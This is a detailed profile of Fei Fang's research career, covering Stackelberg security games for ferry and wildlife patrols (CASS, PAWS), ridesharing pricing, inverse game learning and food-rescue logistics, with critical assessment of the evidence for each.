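# Fei Fang: her career and research, from security games at USC to Carnegie Mellon

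## Education, and the research programme she joined

Fei Fang is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. She combines machine learning with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. She applies them to practical problems, such as where a patrol boat should be while a ferry crosses New York Harbor, or where rangers should walk to find poachers' snares.

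Fang's hometown is Changzhou, near Shanghai. According to an interview with her by USC Graduate School, she graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing in July 2011 and started a doctorate at the University of Southern California (USC) that August. Her Tsinghua degree was in electronic engineering, according to *Fei Fang*, her entry in ExpertFile's directory of academics. She finished her doctorate in computer science in June 2016, then spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society (CRCS), hosted by the computer scientists David Parkes and Barbara Grosz. CRCS's *Year in Review 2016* (2017) gives August 2017 as the date of her move to Carnegie Mellon as an assistant professor. She is now an associate professor there, according to Aspen Digital's *Fei Fang*.

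Her adviser at USC was Milind Tambe, who ran a research group called Teamcore. In her dissertation, *Towards Addressing Spatio-Temporal Aspects in Security Games*, Fang (2016) recalls joining the group "without much knowledge about research" and credits Tambe's commitment to real problems with having "shaped my philosophy of research". Students routinely thank their advisers, so this is weak evidence of his influence. Soon afterwards, she also thanks a US Coast Guard analyst and the staff of several conservation groups, which is unusual for a thesis in game theory.

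### Teamcore in 2011

The group she joined already had software in the hands of security agencies. Tambe (2011), in *Game Theory for Security*, listed four systems that year, all of which produce randomized schedules:

| System | User | What it schedules | Status in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles International Airport | Checkpoints on the roads into the airport; dog patrols in the terminals | In use since 2007 |
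| IRIS | Federal Air Marshal Service | Air marshals on flights | In use since 2009 |
| GUARDS | Transportation Security Administration | Staff and equipment for airport protection | Under evaluation |
| PROTECT | US Coast Guard | Boat patrols in the port of Boston | In use since April |

PROTECT was four months old when Fang arrived. The Boston trial involved five to ten response boats and one cutter, according to USC Viterbi's *USC Engineering Anti-Terrorism System Begins Tests in Boston Harbor* (2011). Craig Baldwin, the Coast Guard analyst named in Fang's acknowledgements, set a modest test of success, which was whether the crews could keep to the schedules without organizational trouble.

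It is harder to establish whether any of this made anyone safer, because attacks on airports and harbors are so rare that you can learn almost nothing by counting them. In *Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, Tambe concedes that his group cannot run controlled experiments on deployed systems. He turns to the narrower question of whether the schedules are better than what human schedulers or a simple dice roll would produce. His evidence that they are includes simulations, laboratory games in which people earned money by slipping past the guards, and mock attacks.

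Some of the better data come from Boston, where An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, compared Coast Guard patrols before and after the software was introduced. Before, the patrols followed a weekly pattern, with few on one day and many on another, and crews visited the more valuable targets often on some days and seldom on others. Afterwards, the day with few patrols disappeared and the valuable targets got steady attention. A Coast Guard team playing terrorists judged the new patrols the better deterrent. The crews also began to report illicit activity in the port, where there had been no documented reports before. An and colleagues count this in the system's favor, but the crews had received better guidance on how to patrol at about the same time, and nobody can separate the two effects. PROTECT appears to have made the patrols less predictable and better targeted, but how many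 attacks it deterred, if any, is unknown.

### The game between guard and attacker

All four systems are based on the Stackelberg security game, a model named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first and the others react. In the game, a defender has some number of guards and a larger number of targets to protect, and an attacker picks one target. A pure strategy for the defender is a choice of which targets to guard. With four targets and two guards, for example, one pure strategy is to cover targets 1 and 2.

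Each target has four payoffs. The attacker and the defender each have one for an attack when the target is guarded and one for an attack when it is unguarded. These payoffs can differ by any amount from target to target, as long as guarding the attacked target leaves the defender better off and the attacker worse off.

Now suppose the attacker can watch before he acts. With fewer guards than targets, any fixed plan leaves something bare, and a patient observer will find out what. So the defender commits to a *mixed strategy*, a probability distribution over definite plans, and draws a fresh plan from it each day. The attacker may learn the probabilities perfectly well. What he can't learn is today's draw. From the mixed strategy one can work out each target's *coverage probability* c, the chance that a guard is there when the attack comes, and the attacker's expected payoff at that target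 is then

c × (payoff if guarded) + (1 − c) × (payoff if unguarded).

A small example shows how this helps. One guard protects two targets, worth 10 and 5 to the attacker if unguarded and 0 if guarded. The game is zero-sum, meaning the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The guard stands at the richer target with probability c and at the poorer one with probability 1 − c. Attacking the richer target therefore yields 10(1 − c) on average, and attacking the poorer one yields 5c. The attacker chooses whichever is larger.

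| Guard's schedule | Attack the richer target | Attack the poorer target | What a watchful attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the richer target (c = 1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Always at the poorer target (c = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Coin toss (c = 1/2) | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Two days in three at the richer target (c = 2/3) | 10/3 | 10/3 | 10/3 |

Raising c makes the richer target less attractive to the attacker and the poorer one more attractive, so the defender does best when the two are equal. This happens when 10(1 − c) = 5c, or c = 2/3. The attacker can then expect 10/3, a third less than against the best fixed post. A coin toss, though random, does no better than guarding the richer target every day, because the defender spends too much time at the poorer one.

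Real cases are rarely zero-sum, so targets that are equally attractive to the attacker can matter very differently to the defender. *Stackelberg Security Games*, a survey by Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), gives an example with four targets and two guards in which the best coverage probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Under the formula above, the attacker's expected payoff is exactly 0 at every target, so he has no reason to prefer one. The defender, however, loses 0.5 on average if he attacks the first target and about 4.7 if he attacks the fourth. The standard solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the attacker breaks such ties in the defender's favor. This is reasonable because, as the survey explains, the defender can move a little coverage from the first target to the others, which makes the attacker strictly prefer the first target while she loses almost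 nothing.

The mathematics is simple for two targets but becomes difficult as the number of possible assignments grows. In his MIRI interview, Tambe gives the example of 20 air marshals and 1,000 flights, which allows more than 10^41 assignments, too many to list in any computer's memory. One alternative is to solve directly for the probability that each flight is covered. This works as long as the probabilities can be turned back into a real schedule, but restrictions on the guards can make that impossible. For example, if one guard can cover only targets 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4 together, some sets of coverage probabilities match no feasible schedule. Much of the research at Teamcore, including Fang's, looked for compact but still usable ways to describe a schedule.

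### Attackers who make mistakes

The guarantee of 10/3 holds against an attacker who reads the odds correctly and always picks the best target. Real people misjudge. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, pointed out that ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS all assumed a perfectly rational adversary, and that the assumption could make the systems less effective. (Rong Yang was a fellow student at Teamcore. Fang's acknowledgements thank her for help with research, and with life generally, during Fang's first year.)

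In the zero-sum example, a defender isn't harmed if her opponent is worse than she feared, but she misses a chance to do better. At c = 2/3 both targets yield 10/3, so even a muddled attacker gets 10/3. If he picks his target by tossing a coin, she should keep the guard at the richer target every day, which cuts his average gain to 2.5. Outside zero-sum games, an attacker's mistake can also hurt the defender, as it would if he hit the fourth target in the survey's example.

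Quantal response, a model that Teamcore borrowed from behavioral economics, covers the ground between the perfect attacker and the coin-tosser. The attacker chooses better options more often, but not always. If U_i is his expected payoff from target i, he attacks it with probability

q_i = e^(λU_i) / Σ_j e^(λU_j),

where the sum runs over all the targets and λ measures how sharply he discriminates. At λ = 0 he chooses at random; as λ grows without limit he becomes perfectly rational. Take the guard who tosses a coin, so that the two targets are worth 5 and 2.5 to the attacker. With λ = 0.5 he picks the richer one about 78 percent of the time, and with λ = 1.5 about 98 percent. For any finite λ the defender's best schedule in this example shifts some time from the poorer target to the richer one, beyond two days in three. She pays for this if she has misjudged her man. At c = 0.8, for instance,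 a perfectly rational attacker would go to the poorer target and collect 4.

PROTECT was the first real-world security system to use the quantal-response model, as far as An and colleagues knew. They cite earlier laboratory work in which it had modeled human subjects better than its competitors. For the port of Boston they chose λ = 1.5, because schedules built on that value did best on average against simulated attackers with λ anywhere between 0.5 and 4. In those simulations the schedules also beat ones designed for a perfectly rational attacker. The gap widened when the boats didn't keep to the plan, because planning against a perfectly rational attacker tends to leave several targets exactly tied as the weakest. When a crew is called away to other duties, one of those targets easily becomes an opening. A quantal-response schedule typically has a single weakest target, so departures from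 the plan do less damage.

But all of that evidence is about simulated attackers who follow the formula. Nobody had data on how real terrorists choose targets in a harbor, and the range for λ came partly from the judgment of Coast Guard experts. An and colleagues left the choice of λ for future work.

Researchers at Teamcore later replaced the expected payoff in the formula with a weighted sum of the target's coverage probability, the attacker's reward and his penalty. Fang presents this version, called *subjective utility* quantal response, as standard in her dissertation. The weights need not match a correct calculation. For example, an attacker who fears guards far more than the odds warrant has a large negative weight on coverage. In experiments, the revised model predicted people's choices better than plain quantal response, and it suits situations with many past attacks from which to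 estimate the weights.

### What the first models left out

The early models were based on airports and harbors, and Fang argues that they fit other settings poorly. She calls this work the "first generation" of security games, and in her thesis she sets out to remove four of its simplifications.

The early targets were stationary or could be treated as if they were. An airport terminal doesn't move, and an air marshal and an attacker on the same plane move with it. Protecting a ferry with a patrol boat is different, because the boat has to be near the ferry at the right moment. The attacker chooses when to strike as well as what to strike, so he has infinitely many options even if there is only one ferry.

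The targets were also separate items on a list, which doesn't suit a forest. People who cut wood illegally enter from the edge and decide how far in to go, so the defender has to spread patrols over a continuous stretch of land.

The models also treated an attack as a single event that follows long surveillance, an assumption that is plausible for terrorism but not for poaching. Fang notes that rangers in one Ugandan conservation area can find more than a thousand snares in a year. A poacher who sets snares that often can't study the patrols at length before each trip, and may be relying on old observations of the rangers. He also loses relatively little if he fails, so he plans less carefully. However, frequent attacks give the defender data, which is almost never available in counterterrorism.

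The last simplification was that the models ignored terrain or represented it crudely. A coverage probability for each square on a map solves the mathematical problem, but a ranger on foot can't follow it. Rangers need a complete route that they can walk and that uses the ridgelines and streams along which animals move.

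## The doctorate: ferries, forests and poachers, 2011 to 2016

### Ferries

Fang's first major project at USC was to protect ferries with a handful of patrol boats. She was concerned about attacks by small boats packed with explosives, like those on the warship USS Cole and the tanker Limburg. Guards can't recognize such a boat until it is very close to the ferry.

The attacker can strike at any moment of a crossing, so he has infinitely many options. Considering only attacks at, say, every second minute makes the number finite, but the defender may then guard the ferries well at those times and badly in between, when a real attacker could still strike.

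His expected gain from attacking a given ferry at a given time is

(1 − C·ω)·U,

where U is the value to him of a successful attack at that time, ω is the probability that a patrol boat is within range of the ferry, and C is the probability that a boat within range stops him. U can vary along the route, since a ferry standing at its dock may be easier to hit than one under way. The game is zero-sum, so the defender looks for the schedule that makes the attacker's largest gain, over all ferries and all times, as small as possible.

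*Protecting Moving Targets with Multiple Mobile Resources* (Fang, Jiang and Tambe, 2013) presents a solution, which Fang describes at length in her dissertation. She calls the solver CASS, for "continuous attacker strategies".

CASS first simplifies the defender's side. If a boat can change course every two minutes, and must be at one of 11 points along the ferry route each time, it has up to 11^16 possible routes over half an hour, or about 46 quadrillion, ignoring its speed limit. For each two-minute step and each pair of points, CASS keeps only the probability that the boat moves from one to the other, which takes 1,815 numbers. This is a bit like counting the traffic on each road instead of following every car. The probabilities in each step must add up to 1, the flow into a point must equal the flow out, and moves that are too fast for the boat get probability zero. Many mixtures of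 routes can produce the same flows, but ω depends only on the flows, so the defender loses nothing by this shortcut.

The attacker's infinitely many options are the harder part. Boats and ferries move at constant speed within a step, so CASS can work out in advance, for every possible boat movement, when the boat would come within range of a ferry and when it would leave that range. These moments divide the step into sub-intervals. No boat enters or leaves range during a sub-interval, so ω is constant. U changes linearly, so the attacker's gain does too, and it is highest at one end of the sub-interval. Only one moment in each sub-interval can therefore be the attacker's best.

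Fang gives an example with a single boat, in which C is 0.8 and the ferry's value falls from 2 to 1 during the step. At the start, the boat is within range with probability 0.5, so the attacker expects (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) × 2 = 1.2. At the end, it is never within range, and he expects 1. He can get 1.7 by attacking at a moment in between, when the ferry is still worth that much and the boat, whichever way it is going, has either left the range or not yet reached it. Checking only the start and end of the step would miss this better attack.

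The remaining problem is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. CASS chooses the flows that minimize a number z, which must be at least as large as the attacker's best gain in every sub-interval, for every ferry. Fang proves that the result is exact for boats that change course only at the fixed times. Boats that could turn at any time might do somewhat better.

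She tested the method in simulations with three ferries and two patrol boats over 30 minutes. In her main example, a schedule designed only for attacks at fixed times limited the attacker to 3.50 at those times, but he could get 4.99 by striking just after the fourth minute. CASS cut his maximum to 3.82. Fang calls this a 30 percent reduction, but her figures give 23 percent. The slip may have arisen because 4.99 is about 30 percent more than 3.82. In further tests with randomly chosen ferry values, CASS also beat the strategy that Fang says was in use, in which the boats pick a ferry at random and escort it all the way. The fixed-time method sometimes did worse than that strategy.

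Many schedules share the same worst case, but some protect better than others when the attacker can't strike at his ideal moment, perhaps because of where he has to launch his boat. Fang therefore added a second stage, which breaks the flows into complete routes and goes through each route stop by stop, replacing a stop whenever another gives at least as much protection at every moment and more at some. In the main example, this left the attacker's maximum gain at 3.82 but lowered his average gain over all ferries and times from 3.40 to 2.88. The resulting plan was hard to predict. One way of turning it into patrols gave 3,958 pairs of routes, and even the most likely pair came up less than 2 percent of the time.

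CASS scales poorly with the number of boats because it tracks their movements jointly. With four boats, even a coarse version with five positions and seven time points needed 2.7 million variables and ran out of memory. Fang considered this acceptable, since New York had only about three or four boats to schedule. *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Spatio-Temporal Security Games* (2017) removed the dependence on the number of patrols.

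According to Fang, the US Coast Guard began using CASS to protect the Staten Island Ferry in April 2013. The previous August, the Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012) had described PROTECT, the patrol software first used in Boston, as under development and testing in New York. Fang writes that the ferry version "fundamentally altered" earlier tactics, but her evidence for its quality comes entirely from simulations. The schedule comparison and mock attacks in Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) concern the earlier PROTECT system. The journalist Robert Johnson (2013) called PROTECT "the real reason" that millions of New Yorkers feel safe on the ferry, but even if he was right, that doesn't show they were safer. The Coast Guard's adoption of the schedules suggests that crews could follow them, but whether the schedules protected the ferry better than the old patrols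 did is unknown.

### Poachers with old information

Fang also contributed to work led by her colleague Matthew P. Johnson on a model of illegal wood-cutting, in which villagers walk deeper into a forest as long as the next step is worth the risk. The best patrols form a band that is just dense enough at each point that villagers gain nothing by going further.

Poaching required a bigger change to the theory. Earlier models of poaching divided time into rounds but assumed that poachers always knew the rangers' current strategy. Fang thought this was unrealistic for people who set snares so often. With Tambe and the computer scientist Peter Stone, she proposed *green security games*, in which attackers may act on outdated information about the patrols.

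Each round might last a month. The defender picks a mixed strategy for the round, and c_t is the resulting list of coverage probabilities in round t. The attackers respond to a weighted average of recent strategies:

η_t = α_0·c_t + α_1·c_(t−1) + … + α_Γ·c_(t−Γ).

The weights α add up to 1, and Γ (gamma) is the number of past rounds that the attackers remember. If α_0 is 1, they know the current strategy exactly, as in the older models. If α_1 is 1, they rely entirely on what the rangers did in the previous round. They choose targets based on this belief according to subjective utility quantal response, so they often make mistakes as well.

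Fang explains why old information matters with a simpler example, in which the poachers do not make mistakes. A ranger guards one of two equally valuable areas each day and has chosen between them at random all year. The poachers split their snares evenly between the areas, and the ranger catches half of them. In January she guards only the first area for two weeks. The poachers don't notice at first, so she still catches half. Then they notice and move all their snares to the second area, just as she switches to guarding it. She catches every snare for the next two weeks, and 75 percent over the month.

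This is a little too good, because if the poachers kept reacting only to the previous two weeks, the ranger could keep switching and catch every snare forever. Fang adds that the ranger must expect them to adapt further, but the formula can't represent a poacher who works out that the ranger is alternating.

She offers two ways to plan. One is to plan a few rounds ahead, carry out the first step, and then plan again. The other is to find a short cycle of strategies for the rangers to repeat, which is easier to explain to people in the field. For attackers who base their choices only on the previous round, Fang proves that the best cycle of M strategies achieves at least about 1 − 1/M of the best possible result in a long game, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. That is half for a cycle of two and three quarters for a cycle of four. Finding the best cycle is a hard problem, however, and her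 software solves it only approximately.

Looking ahead has no such guarantee, because a ranger may keep postponing her best move. Suppose a poacher always goes to whichever of two areas the ranger didn't guard last time. Catching him in the first area is worth 2 to her, catching him in the second is worth 100, and guarding the first while he is in the second is worth 3. When he is due in the second area, a ranger who looks two rounds ahead guards the first, because 3 now and 100 next time add up to more than 100 now and 2 next time. In the next round she makes the same plan again. She averages about 3 per round, whereas alternating between the areas would average 51. Fang's remedy is to give less weight to expected future gains.

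Her larger test used 32 simulated games, each with 100 attackers, ten targets, four guards and 100 rounds. When the attackers relied only on the previous round, both planning methods did significantly better than a fixed strategy based on the old assumption, and better than doing what looked best in the current round. The advantage was clear as long as the attackers gave the current strategy less than half the weight in their belief. It disappeared when the attackers knew the current strategy exactly, because there was no delay to exploit.

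A longer memory also helps the poachers. Rangers who alternated between two strategies gained almost nothing against poachers who weighed the last two rounds equally, because the average of those rounds never changed. In another test, rangers who underestimated the poachers' memory became exploitable themselves, while moderate overestimates did little harm. Fang assumed that rangers know how many rounds poachers remember and how much weight they give each one, and left learning this from data to future work.

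Fang found a better way to learn how poachers weigh risk and reward. Earlier work treated each snare as the work of a separate poacher and looked for the preferences that best explained that one choice. If a poacher set a snare in the better-guarded of two otherwise similar areas, the best explanation would be, absurdly, that he was irresistibly drawn to guards. Fang's method instead starts with a range of plausible preferences and adjusts their probabilities slightly with each snare. In simulation, this did nearly as well as knowing the true preferences, though she gave the method a starting estimate that was correct or close to it. Nobody had tested any of this planning on real poachers. ExpertFile lists an Outstanding Paper Award for her work in the computational sustainability track of IJCAI 2015, the conference where she presented green security games.

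### PAWS

Yang, Ford and colleagues (2014) introduced PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, in *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers*. They designed it for Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, which they divided into one-kilometer squares. They assumed that squares with more animals attract more poachers, and calculated how often rangers should visit each one. To keep distances simple, they treated all the land as grassland. Fang's contribution was to turn their system into something rangers could use. She told Research & Development World that patrols in most parks were "poorly planned, reactive rather than pro-active, and habitual".

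The first field test of PAWS, in Uganda in spring 2014, lasted three days. One suggested route crossed a body of water, so the rangers walked around it. By November, Fang was working with two conservation groups, Panthera and Rimba. That month, a team in Malaysia tested the software for four days in a much hillier forest, home to tigers and elephants. PAWS suggested a route due north, but the ground was so steep that the patrol headed northwest instead.

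Fang writes that the importance of terrain came as a surprise. The tests also revealed other weaknesses. PAWS treated the value of each square as known, although animals move and the data were thin. Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) explain in *PAWS* that for the Malaysian test, the team had taken counts of animals and human activity from the previous six months and spread them over neighboring squares to fill the gaps. PAWS also couldn't produce detailed routes for a large area, and its coverage probabilities might not match any possible set of routes. If there are four squares, with the base camp in the first, and a day's walk covers the first square and one other, then the first square must get at least as much coverage as the other three put together, even if the ideal solution gives it less.

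The redesign keeps the one-kilometer squares as the poachers' targets but divides each into 50-meter pieces that record the terrain. PAWS then builds a layer over these pieces, which Fang calls a "street map" of the forest. It marks the base camps and the points where a patrol can easily cross from one square to the next, and connects the points within each square by the least tiring path. PAWS counts a kilometer of climbing as eight extra kilometers on the flat, adjusts for steepness, and forbids slopes above 30 degrees. It also adds distance when a route leaves a ridgeline or stream. Rangers find these easier to walk along, and tigers and poachers use them too. Some of the researchers went on patrol in the forest and found signs of people and animals along the ridges.

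For a typical patrol in Malaysia, about 9,000 terrain pieces were within reach. The street map reduced these to about 194 points in 23 squares. That still left about a trillion possible routes, so PAWS generates them only as needed:

1. It calculates the best coverage probability for each square, ignoring routes.
2. It looks for a mixture of routes that would produce this coverage, adding promising routes one at a time.
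3. If no mixture works, it derives a rule that the coverage has broken, such as the one about the base camp above, and returns to the first step with the rule added.
4. If a mixture works, that is the patrol plan.

To deal with uncertain animal numbers, PAWS gives each square a range of values, which is narrower where rangers have patrolled more. It then chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case shortfall, meaning how much better the rangers could have done if they had known the true values. The finished plan typically contained about a dozen routes with a probability above one in a thousand.

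However, Fang's account of the deployed PAWS system does not include the most original part of green security games, which is planning around poachers' outdated beliefs. She kept the assumption that poachers observe the current strategy.

### What the patrols found

By the time of Fang's dissertation, teams of three to seven people were regularly using PAWS at one site in Malaysia. She compares what they found with the results of earlier patrols in the same conservation area, which were surveying tigers:

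| | All PAWS patrols | PAWS routes through unexplored areas | Earlier tiger survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance walked (km) | 130 | 20 | 625 |
| Signs of human activity per km | 0.86 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Signs of animals per km | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

The PAWS patrols found about 50 percent more human signs per kilometer. Fang warns that this is "not a fair comparison", because the patrols had different objectives. The teams may also have walked in different places and seasons, or looked harder for different things. The sample is also small, since 130 kilometers is about two weeks of walking at the patrols' average of 9.3 kilometers a day. The figure for unexplored areas is encouraging, because it suggests that PAWS can find promising places where nobody has patrolled, but it is based on only about 22 signs.

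The numbers are even weaker evidence about poaching itself. The human signs included a cigarette lighter, marks on trees and an old poachers' camp, and finding these doesn't remove a snare or save an animal. Changes in the count are also hard to interpret, because good routes should lead rangers to more signs at first, but if the patrols then frightened poachers away, there would be fewer signs to find. Fang reasonably takes the results as evidence that PAWS can guide patrols toward poaching hotspots, but they can't show that it reduced poaching. Testing that properly would require comparable areas patrolled with and without the software.

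Patrol planners told the team that the routes PAWS was most likely to suggest were close to the ones they would have drawn themselves. That similarity is useful if the aim is to save planners work, but it makes a large improvement over their own routes less likely. The clearest progress was in practicality, as patrollers said the new routes mostly followed ridgelines and were easier to walk than those in the first trial. In an example from August 2015, patrollers kept close to the suggested path. Fang was modest about PAWS, telling Design World in 2016 that it "addresses one facet of the problem".

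*Deploying PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) described the new system, and Fang's work won an Innovative Application Award that year at IAAI, a conference on applications of AI. Her dissertation was runner-up for the 2016 Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award, according to ExpertFile. A company called Armorway was due to take over maintaining PAWS and expanding it to other Panthera sites.

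## Harvard and the first years at Carnegie Mellon, 2016 to 2020

Fang moved to Carnegie Mellon in August 2017, after her year at Harvard, and joined the Institute for Software Research in the School of Computer Science. *Three CMU Faculty Named 2022 Sloan Fellows* (Aupperlee and Duffy, 2022) still places her there in February 2022. In these years she began to study people other than attackers, such as drivers choosing between fares and volunteers deciding whether to deliver food.

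### Ridesharing

The Harvard fellowship partly funded Fang's research on how companies like Uber and Lyft set prices, which she did with David Parkes, one of her hosts, and Hongyao Ma, also at Harvard. These companies can offer drivers trips but can't make them accept. *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ma, Fang and Parkes, 2018) attributes many refusals to prices that don't account for what happens after the trip. For example, drivers may turn down a trip to a quiet suburb because they expect a long wait there for their next fare.

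Their main example begins ten minutes before the end of the Super Bowl, with a driver at the stadium. Every ten minutes of driving or waiting costs her 10, and stopping work ten minutes early costs her 5. A simple pricing rule balances supply and demand separately at each place and time. Few people want to leave yet, so under this rule a trip pays her at most 20. When she arrives, there are too many drivers, and her next fare only covers the cost of that trip. If she stays at the stadium instead, she can pick up a fan after the game for a fare of 50.

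| | Takes the early trip | Waits for the game to end |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | 20 + 10 | 50 |
| Driving and waiting | −20 | −20 |
| Stopping early | −5 | −5 |
| Profit | 5 | 25 |

The driver is right to refuse, and refusing also helps the riders, because fans leaving the game value a ride far more than the people leaving early. If all three drivers in the example follow the simple rule, the total value to riders minus the drivers' costs is at most 25. In the best plan, the drivers wait at the stadium or head there before the game ends. Ma and colleagues put the value of this plan at 205, although the amounts they list add up to 215.

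Their mechanism starts from this best plan. Drivers flow through a network of places and times, much as patrol boats do in CASS, Fang's ferry software. Each trip adds the rider's value and subtracts the driver's cost, and a linear program finds the flow with the highest total. The mechanism then sets the price of each trip:

price = (value of an extra driver at the start) − (value of an extra driver at the destination) + (cost of the trip).

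The value of an extra driver is how much the best total would rise with one more driver at that place and time. In one version of the example, an extra driver at the stadium after the game could serve a fan who would pay 90 for a trip that costs 20, so the driver adds 70. She adds nothing at the destination, because the planning period is over when she arrives. The price is therefore 70 − 0 + 20 = 90. A trip to a place that will soon need drivers would be cheaper.

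Each trip starts where the previous one ended, so most of these terms cancel when a driver adds up her earnings, leaving the value of an extra driver at the place and time where she started. She can't increase that value by choosing another route through the same plan.

Ma and colleagues also prove that a driver doesn't gain by disrupting the plan. If she refuses a trip, the mechanism doesn't punish her but computes a new plan and new prices from the current situation. Their proof uses the fact that drivers in the same place are closer substitutes for each other than drivers in different places. They also show why the mechanism should keep prices fixed when everyone follows the plan. In another example, a driver expects a fare of 5 for waiting where she is. If the mechanism recalculated prices at every step, the fare would drop to 0 by then, and she would have done better to drive to the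 other district and collect 4.

The mechanism guarantees that accepting every trip is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, meaning that whatever has happened so far, no driver can gain by refusing a trip as long as the others accept from then on. From any point, the outcome is also the best still available, and drivers at the same place and time have the same future profit. Ma and colleagues prove that no mechanism can make accepting the best choice whatever the others do while also being efficient, balancing its budget and meeting similar standards of fairness.

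These results need strong assumptions. The platform and the drivers must know all supply and demand over the planning period, including what each rider would pay. Riders want a trip at one exact time and won't wait. Drivers have the same costs, don't care where they end up, and stay available until the end of the period. If riders are patient or drivers want to finish near home, suitable prices may not exist. Riders may also gain by understating what they would pay.

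The evidence comes from simulations. In one, 25 drivers served riders around a stadium, and Ma and colleagues generated 1,000 random cases for each level of demand after the game. Their mechanism produced substantially more value than the simple rule, especially when many fans wanted to leave. But they supplied the mechanism with the exact demand, which a real company would have to forecast.

### Learning payoffs from play

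Unlike a ridesharing company, which can ask riders what a trip is worth to them, a defender can't ask an attacker how much he values each target. At Carnegie Mellon, Fang worked on this problem with Chun Kai Ling and Zico Kolter. *What Game Are We Playing?* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2018) reverses the usual task of game theory by working back from the players' moves to their payoffs.

Perfectly rational players make this difficult. A perfectly rational player who chooses repeatedly between options worth 1.0 and 1.1 takes the second every time, and would do the same if it were worth 100. His choices show which option is better but not by how much. They also switch abruptly when the other option becomes more valuable, so a learning program that adjusts its guesses in small steps gets no useful signal until it reaches that point.

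Ling and colleagues therefore give each player a small reward for unpredictability. In a zero-sum game, let u and v be the two players' mixed strategies and P the table of payoffs from the first player to the second. The first player tries to minimize, and the second to maximize,

uᵀPv + Σ u_i log u_i − Σ v_j log v_j.

The first term is the ordinary expected payoff. The other two are entropy terms, which favor spreading probability over many moves. The solution is unique and changes smoothly with P. Each player's strategy is a quantal response to the other's, with the rationality measure λ fixed at 1.

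When the options are worth 1.0 and 1.1, this player takes the second about 52.5 percent of the time. An observer can now work out the difference in value from these choices, since log(0.525/0.475) is about 0.1. She still can't tell whether the options are worth 1.0 and 1.1 or 5.0 and 5.1.

In a real game, each player's best move depends on the other's strategy, so the observer needs a more elaborate method:

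1. Guess the payoffs P.
2. Solve the game to find how often each player should make each move.
3. Measure how well these probabilities fit the observed moves.
4. Calculate how a tiny change in each payoff would affect the fit, adjust P in the direction that improves it, and repeat.

The fourth step is the main contribution. Differentiating the equations that the solution satisfies shows how u and v change with P. This requires solving one more linear system, built from the same matrix that the solver already uses. A neural network can include the whole procedure as a layer, and so learn, for example, how payoffs depend on the weather.

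The method can't recover every game. A table with n rows and m columns has n × m unknown payoffs, but the equations impose only about n + m constraints, so many different games produce the same behavior. The observer has to assume some structure that leaves fewer unknowns.

One experiment used a simplified problem in computer security. A defender divides five analysts between two targets, and each analyst has an even chance of stopping an attack on the target she guards, so two analysts on the same target miss one attack in four. In a harder version, the attacker strikes twice and can switch targets if the first attack fails, since a failure suggests that the target is well guarded. Ling and colleagues drew the two targets' values at random and tried to recover them from the defender's moves alone. The estimates generally improved with more data. The two-attack version had an exception, but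 its predictions of the players' strategies kept improving. The players were simulated and followed the quantal-response formula exactly. Real attackers might not, in which case the method could attribute their mistakes to values they don't hold.

Poaching is an obvious use for learning from past attacks, since rangers find snares but don't know how the poachers chose where to set them. Ling and colleagues mention poaching as a case where payoffs depend on temperature and rainfall. PAWS, which began as a tool for planning patrols, later included prediction, according to Fang's biography on Underline, a website for conference talks.

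### Unclaimed food

Fang's longest project at Carnegie Mellon is with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends surplus food from shops and restaurants to organizations serving people in need. Her main collaborator was Zheyuan Ryan Shi, her doctoral student from 2018 to 2023, according to *CV Ryan Shi* (2025).

The nonprofit relies on volunteers to drive the food. A dispatcher posts each delivery on an app and waits for someone to claim it. In *Improving Efficiency of Volunteer-Based Food Rescue Operations*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2020) studied 4,574 deliveries from March 2018 to May 2019. Nobody claimed 672 of them. Regular volunteers claimed another 77 in the last hour, which the researchers attributed to phone calls from the dispatcher.

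They first tried to predict which deliveries were at risk of going unclaimed, using the distance, the weight of the food, the weather and the number of available volunteers nearby. They trained six models on part of the data and then a small neural network to combine their predictions. In tests on later deliveries, volunteers claimed nearly every delivery that the system predicted they would. But the system also wrongly flagged 36 percent of the deliveries that volunteers claimed. Its overall accuracy was 69 percent, which is worse than guessing "claimed" every time, though that guess wouldn't help a dispatcher see which deliveries were at risk.

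The second task was to decide when to ask for help. The app notified volunteers within five miles of the donor, waited 15 minutes, and then notified everyone available. If a delivery was still unclaimed an hour before the pickup deadline, the dispatcher started calling people. Shi and colleagues looked for values of these three numbers that would reduce calls and notifications without lowering the share of deliveries claimed.

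They only had data from when the existing rules were in use, so they had to estimate what would have happened under others. They assumed that the same volunteer would claim the delivery and take just as long to respond to the notification. If she had claimed it seven minutes after an immediate notification, for example, and the new rules notified her five minutes later, she would claim it after 12 minutes. They also assumed that the dispatcher's calls would succeed 40 percent of the time.

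Under these assumptions, one set of rules would reduce the dispatcher's interventions by 24 percent but send 2 percent more notifications. These rules widened the first radius to 5.5 miles and had the dispatcher wait until about half an hour before the deadline to intervene. Shi and colleagues projected about 390 fewer interventions a year.

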